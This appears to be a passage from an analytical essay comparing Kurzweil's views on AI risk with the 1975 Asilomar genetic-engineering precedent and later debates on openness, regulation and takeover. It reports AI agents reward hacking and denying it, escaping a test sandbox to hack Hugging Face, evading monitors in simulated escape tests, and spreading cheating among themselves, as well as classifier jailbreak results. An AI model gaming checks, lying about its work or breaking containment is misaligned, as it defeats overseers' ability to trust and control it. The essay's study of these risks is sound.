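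The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do. Baltimore told Grace that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away, and she found no sign that they had prepared for anything fifteen years away. Kurzweil used the conference as a model for preparing that far ahead. It is a better model for 2026, when human-level AI may be close, than it was for 2014.

The largest practical difference between genetic engineering and AI is enforcement. The essay credits "the industry" with revising the Asilomar guidelines, but NIH, a government agency, revised and enforced them. A researcher who ignored NIH could lose the funding their career depended on. No public body has that power over the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because these labs raise their money from investors and customers.

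The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Most of the money in genetic engineering was still to come at the time of the 1975 conference, though it was closer than the participants knew. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to find that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. He concludes that people need to debate a technology before it becomes a business, and that it is already too late to restrict AI development much.

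Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the genetic engineering guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more to spend on safety. Commercial interest is compatible with strict rules when following them costs little compared with the value of the product. But a frontier AI lab could lose its lead over competitors if a rule delayed its next model by months.

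### The moratorium that the essay left out

Kurzweil begins his account of the precedent with the meeting and never mentions the moratorium before it. The omission became more awkward in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, called for a similar pause in AI. It used an open letter to ask AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, which is close to the length of the biologists' pause.

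Kurzweil declined to sign the letter. In a statement on his website, he said that its criterion was too vague to be practical, and that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also argued that AI had great benefits for medicine, education and energy, and that a more tailored approach could address the signatories' concerns without holding these back.

The first reason fits the precedent well, because Berg's committee named particular experiments and left the rest of biology alone, whereas a system could be "more powerful than GPT-4" in several ways. The reason also fits Kurzweil's long-standing preference for giving up a few dangerous designs and keeping the rest.

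Kurzweil's worry about competitors is serious, but the biologists faced the same problem and solved it without enforcement. It helped that their field was small and its leaders knew one another. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because competition is more intense. If Rees is right, Kurzweil had a good reason to refuse in 2023, but the same reason undermines his use of Asilomar as a model for AI.

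### What AI has instead

AI got its own Asilomar conference in January 2017, and Kurzweil took part. It produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on research, ethics and long-term risk. One is that efforts to reduce AI's risks must be in proportion to the expected impact of those risks, which was the central idea of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Another is that systems that improve or copy themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures. But the principles do not specify those measures. They set no containment levels and list no experiments to defer, and no funder made them a condition of support.

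American states have since passed binding AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that a similar Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

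These laws carry penalties, unlike the principles. But they mostly require each company to write down and follow its own precautions, whereas NIH told every laboratory which precautions each type of experiment required. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that even Asilomar's version of self-regulation eventually led to distrust, because scientists had claimed the right to govern themselves. Companies have much more to gain than those scientists did, so they should expect at least as much distrust.

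The nearest thing to the 1974 moratorium came in 2026, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is physical containment much as the biologists understood it, and OpenAI strengthened it after an actual breach. Unlike the biologists, OpenAI stopped alone, for eleven days, and decided for itself when to start again.

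Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have a say in such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The biologists would have faced a similar accusation if the patent had become public. Still, a power to block particular training runs would let someone outside the laboratory say no, as the 1975 rules did and the state laws mostly do not.

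### Defined missions and encrypted safeguards

Kurzweil suggested two technical measures, and developers now use something like both. The first was to define each AI program's mission. That was simple for the software of 2014, which usually did one job. A modern model will attempt almost any task, so developers write long descriptions of how it should behave and train it to follow them. Businesses then add instructions for a particular task and limit which files and tools the model can access.

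Ordinary software enforces the limits on files and tools, but training only makes a model more likely to obey. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The best result is impressive, but a model that cheated at that rate would still do so 8,000 times in a million tasks.

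Kurzweil's second idea was encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Encryption can stop a thief from reading a stolen copy of a model, and passwords and keys can limit who uses it. Neither reveals whether an authorised user is asking for help with a vaccine or a weapon, so companies use classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that their classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest soon afterwards, a few people still got through every stage. Classifiers protect a model only while it stays on its developer's servers, since anyone who can download a model can run it without them.

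If an AI tries to get around its restrictions, its developer needs containment that works against an intelligent opponent, which the biologists never had to build. They could weaken *E. coli*, count the survivors and trust the count, because the bacteria were not trying to defeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute told AI models to escape from weak simulated enclosures. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones had.

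## Would wide access and better institutions keep AI safe?

Kurzweil wrote that AI was in the hands of one or two billion people, but he did not explain how so many users would stop a dangerous few. Musk, one of the men he was responding to, offered an explanation a year later.

### Wide access as a defence

On 11 December 2015, Musk and the investor Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit research company that they would co-chair. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a more careful ending, "as is possible safely", which is missing from the version on OpenAI's website.

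Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the "best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no person or small group could have "AI superpower". Altman added that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a villain gained control of it.

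Musk and Altman claimed both that wide access stops anyone from dominating everyone else and that it lets defenders match attackers. The second claim depends heavily on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose one person in 100 million would use AI to attempt a mass killing. A million users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, but a billion users would include about ten. To keep the overall danger the same, better defences would have to cut each attacker's chance of success about a thousandfold. Society can recover from the fraud and petty hacking that get through, but it might not recover from even one engineered plague.

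Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, made the same point with the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. If many independent actors can make it, someone will eventually release it by accident, in a war, or for blackmail. Allowing wide access means betting that advanced technology won't favour attackers this strongly, and nobody knows whether it will.

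The blogger Scott Alexander thought OpenAI was preparing for the wrong danger. Levy had asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander replied that if anyone could control the first superintelligence at all, that would be better than we should expect. He was more worried about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Because Dr. Amoral's method is faster, Dr. Good can win only by being well ahead, and publishing all the research gives away that lead and lets the most careless developer set the pace.

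Alexander accepted that openness would be sensible if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. He objected that nobody knew whether it would, and that a monopoly would be far less harmful than extinction.

Bostrom argued that a developer with close rivals would fall behind if it spent six months building a safety mechanism after the rest of its system worked, or if it used a mechanism that made the AI run a hundred times slower. He also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same published code may all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among AIs need not benefit people. He noted that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species they lived alongside.

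He thought openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future, and lets outside researchers examine AI systems for dangers that their makers would rather overlook. But he tentatively concluded that sharing code and science would probably increase existential risk, while openness about safety methods and goals would probably help.

Alexander and Bostrom were not answering Kurzweil, and both were mainly discussing published research, not products like the smartphones in his example. Their objections apply to his argument only if wide access means that many people can build and alter powerful AI. If it means only that many people use AI, the objections largely don't apply, but wide access then doesn't justify much of the reassurance he took from it.

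### Using AI and controlling it

More than a billion people use AI in 2026, but a few frontier labs train the strongest models and decide what the public may do with them. A customer can send a chatbot questions but cannot inspect or retrain it, and the company can change or withdraw it at any time. Kurzweil was right about how widely AI is used, but control of it is much closer to that in the films he dismissed, where a handful of groups hold "the AI".

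Open-weight models are the main exception. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the best of these models about six months behind the best closed ones. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had just signed an open letter in favour of open weights.

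Alexander had become neutral. In 2015 he had assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone who had them could be a frontier lab. But training turned out to need enormous computing power, and someone who downloads a model can use it but not easily improve on it. The six-month gap would also give people some warning. If the labs had learned to control their own models, they could prepare before an uncontrolled model of the same strength became available to everyone.

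Alexander's argument about misuse is more about politics than technology. He thinks governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after the first one. He expects that criminals with open models will probably do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then act. He expects some warning of bioterrorism too, since AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But he admits that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack before a large one.

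He does not extend this patience to an AI takeover. An AI planning one would try to give no warning until it was ready, so waiting for the first disaster would be "folly". This is also a problem for Kurzweil's main remedy, because the institutions he admired have mostly improved by learning from their failures, which a society can do only if it survives them.

### Defenders and attackers in 2026

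Cybersecurity is a good test of whether defenders can keep up, since attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for the same flaws. Kurzweil also used this example in 2000, when he pointed to antivirus software.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against wide access for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations the model so that they could secure their software. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had a head start of about two months. Anthropic was acting on the idea that AI can protect people, but it gave defenders an advantage by restricting access, whereas Musk had proposed widening it.

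A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to repair flaws. AI can make flaws easier to find, but somebody still has to write each fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Defenders have to repair every computer, because an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable.

Open weights would shorten any head start. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Supporters of open weights reply that criminals will get such models whatever the law says, and that honest people can use them for defence. Alexander would be shocked if the defenders avoided even a small disaster, but he thinks the possible benefits are large enough to let them try.

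Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that runs much of the web, and word leaks before most sites have installed the fix. Attackers with similar AI can look for the same flaw. Giving AI to more people does little to get the fix installed sooner. It helps more to have a maintainer who can release the fix quickly, and organisations that can install it at once or take their sites offline until they have.

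It is therefore uncertain whether defenders with AI can keep up, and this probably depends as much on the people and procedures for making repairs as on the AI. That fits Kurzweil's emphasis on institutions better than his emphasis on the number of users. Software is also a favourable case for defence, because a fix can reach millions of computers in days. Nothing can protect millions of people from a new biological virus that quickly.

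### The trouble with fire

Kurzweil used fire as one of his first examples in 2014, and he repeats the comparison in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017). He adds that AI is potentially an existential risk, but that technology has historically helped people more than it has hurt them.

The comparison with fire covers accidents as well as misuse, since a fire can escape the person who lit it. But a fire has no aims, so it does not search for a way around a firebreak or stay small until firefighters leave. A system that pursues a goal might do the equivalent of both if people stood in its way, and people don't have long experience of controlling anything like that.

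In *The Value Loading Problem*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) explained how such a system could go wrong without anyone intending it. He imagined developers who train an AI with pictures of happy, smiling people as examples of good outcomes. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is far more intelligent, it finds that it can score better by filling the world with microscopic smiling faces. Greater intelligence does not correct the mistake, because knowledge about the world does not determine a system's goals. Yudkowsky concluded that it would hardly matter whether "nice people or bad people" built advanced AI first if even the nice people did not know how to make it safe.

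In 2016 the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar case against the sceptical AI researcher Oren Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The danger they described comes from starting a process that is better at achieving objectives than the people who specified them, when the result may be irreversible. The machine doesn't have to be malevolent or conscious. They also rejected the complaint that such warnings ignore AI's benefits, comparing it to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

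Neither article mentions Kurzweil, who had called the problem the most daunting challenge in 2005, but they describe what his 2014 essay lacks. Giving many good people access to AI helps if the danger depends on who has it, but much less if none of them can make it do what they intend.

### AI agents that cheat

In 2015 this was a thought experiment. Developers now see a mild version of it in ordinary work, which they call reward hacking, where an AI agent passes the check on a task without doing the task. Among the 20 models in Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Open-weight models from Nvidia and two Chinese companies were among the worst, so the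 models that people can most freely use and alter are also some of the least reliable.

These numbers are grounds for some optimism, because the spread suggests that developers can reduce cheating a great deal if they try. But the tests used known kinds of task with a known right way to do them. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. All five frontier models cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute used another AI to spot the cheating and warned that it might have missed some.

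AI agents sometimes cheat by going outside the test itself. That same month, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. METR collected these cases one by one, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, but they show that it happens in practice and not only in Yudkowsky's hypothetical scenarios.

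Altman had hoped that many AIs would restrain a bad one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating can also spread among them. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents were working together, and rivals with different owners might watch one another more suspiciously. But the agents came from only six models, and if a few companies make most of the world's AI, Bostrom's worry about shared flaws applies to that AI as well.

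Paul Christiano thinks incidents like these are connected to the risk of an AI takeover, although none of them is a takeover and an agent that fakes a test result may have no larger ambitions. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. Training rewards models for high scores, and models that learn to get high scores by cheating may come to treat human oversight as an obstacle too. In his November lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run things as humans do today, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

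Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave no single current method better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because the threat of a rival stealing its work would keep a lab from slowing down. This is Bostrom's argument about close races, now made by a board member of OpenAI, whose founders promised to share their research.

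His percentages are one expert's judgement, and no experiment could confirm them in advance. They deserve weight because he has spent his career on the problem and has seen how the labs work. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### Were the fears exaggerated?

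Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, criticised this kind of worry from the opposite side. He compared the case for working on hostile AI to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a mugger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. He thought a few clever people had used this kind of argument to frighten rich donors, flattering themselves and earning a living from it, while more probable dangers were underfunded.

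The puzzle is a problem for arguments that multiply a tiny probability by billions of future lives. It is a weak objection to worrying about a danger that informed people put at 10%, and Evans gave no estimate of his own. Some people who warn about AI do profit from the subject, but so do many who play down the danger, and we can't judge how likely the danger is from either group's motives.

"The Double-Edged Absurdity of Ray Kurzweil's Metaphor" argued that Kurzweil was too gloomy, because a double-edged sword implies equal parts good and harm, while technology is at worst 99% good and 1% bad. Wilczyński (2015), in *Response to: The Double-Edged Absurdity of Ray Kurzweil's Metaphor*, replied that a cut finger is not an existential threat. This seems right, since counting good and bad uses is a poor way to judge the danger if a single bad use could end humanity. Kurzweil also never claimed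 that the good and harm were equal.

### Kurzweil's second TIME essay

Kurzweil returned to the subject in June 2024 with *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. It is better than the first essay where that essay was weakest. He wrote that developers should align AI with humanity's wellbeing, and that nobody would fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent system, however well it explained them. He recommended research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make an AI report what it knows instead of what people want to hear. Christiano's research centre had proposed that problem.

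He also conceded that the same technology serves both defence and attack. An AI general enough to stop an incoming nuclear strike could also launch an offensive, and a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital could deliver a bomb. Superintelligence might be so decisive in war that the great powers would race to build it and neglect alignment.

These concessions are hard to reconcile with the views Kurzweil kept. He still wanted the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed" so that its effects would reflect the values of humanity as a whole. But if defensive AI can also attack, distributing it gives it to attackers as well as defenders. He cited the avoidance of nuclear war to show that people can handle dangerous weapons, yet only a few governments have ever held nuclear weapons, and few people think the world would be safer if everyone had them.

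Kurzweil offered two new reasons for hope. One was that each step towards superintelligence has to win "market acceptance", which gives developers strong incentives to make AI beneficial. Customers do punish faults they can see, and public rankings like Gray Swan's reveal more of them. But if a model cheats well, its buyer will think it succeeded. Labs also use powerful models internally before selling them, or never sell them at all, and customers can't reject models they aren't offered. For example, the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so while taking a test, when no customer was using them.

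Kurzweil's other argument was that AI will reflect human values because it grows out of human civilization and "will *be* us". This is partly right, since today's models learn from an enormous body of human writing. But Yudkowsky's imaginary AI also learned from human examples and still learned the wrong lesson. If Kurzweil meant that people will literally merge with AI, he expects human-level AI in 2029 but brain–computer interfaces to start extending human thought only in the 2030s, so very capable AI would exist separately from us for at least a few years. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, criticised the book for neglecting the existential dilemmas of such changes. That is a little harsh, since Kurzweil named many of them in the extract, though he did not resolve them.

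Kurzweil's most important remedy in 2024 was still better governance and institutions, which he described in nearly the same words as in 2014. By then he could point to the European Union's AI Act and a declaration by 28 countries on safe development, and he wrote that the key question was how quickly policymakers could learn from their mistakes. This is a reasonable plan against misuse, but to prevent loss of control, institutions would have to act before the first serious mistake, probably by slowing the most dangerous work. Kurzweil thought it "very difficult to usefully restrict" the development of any fundamental AI capability.
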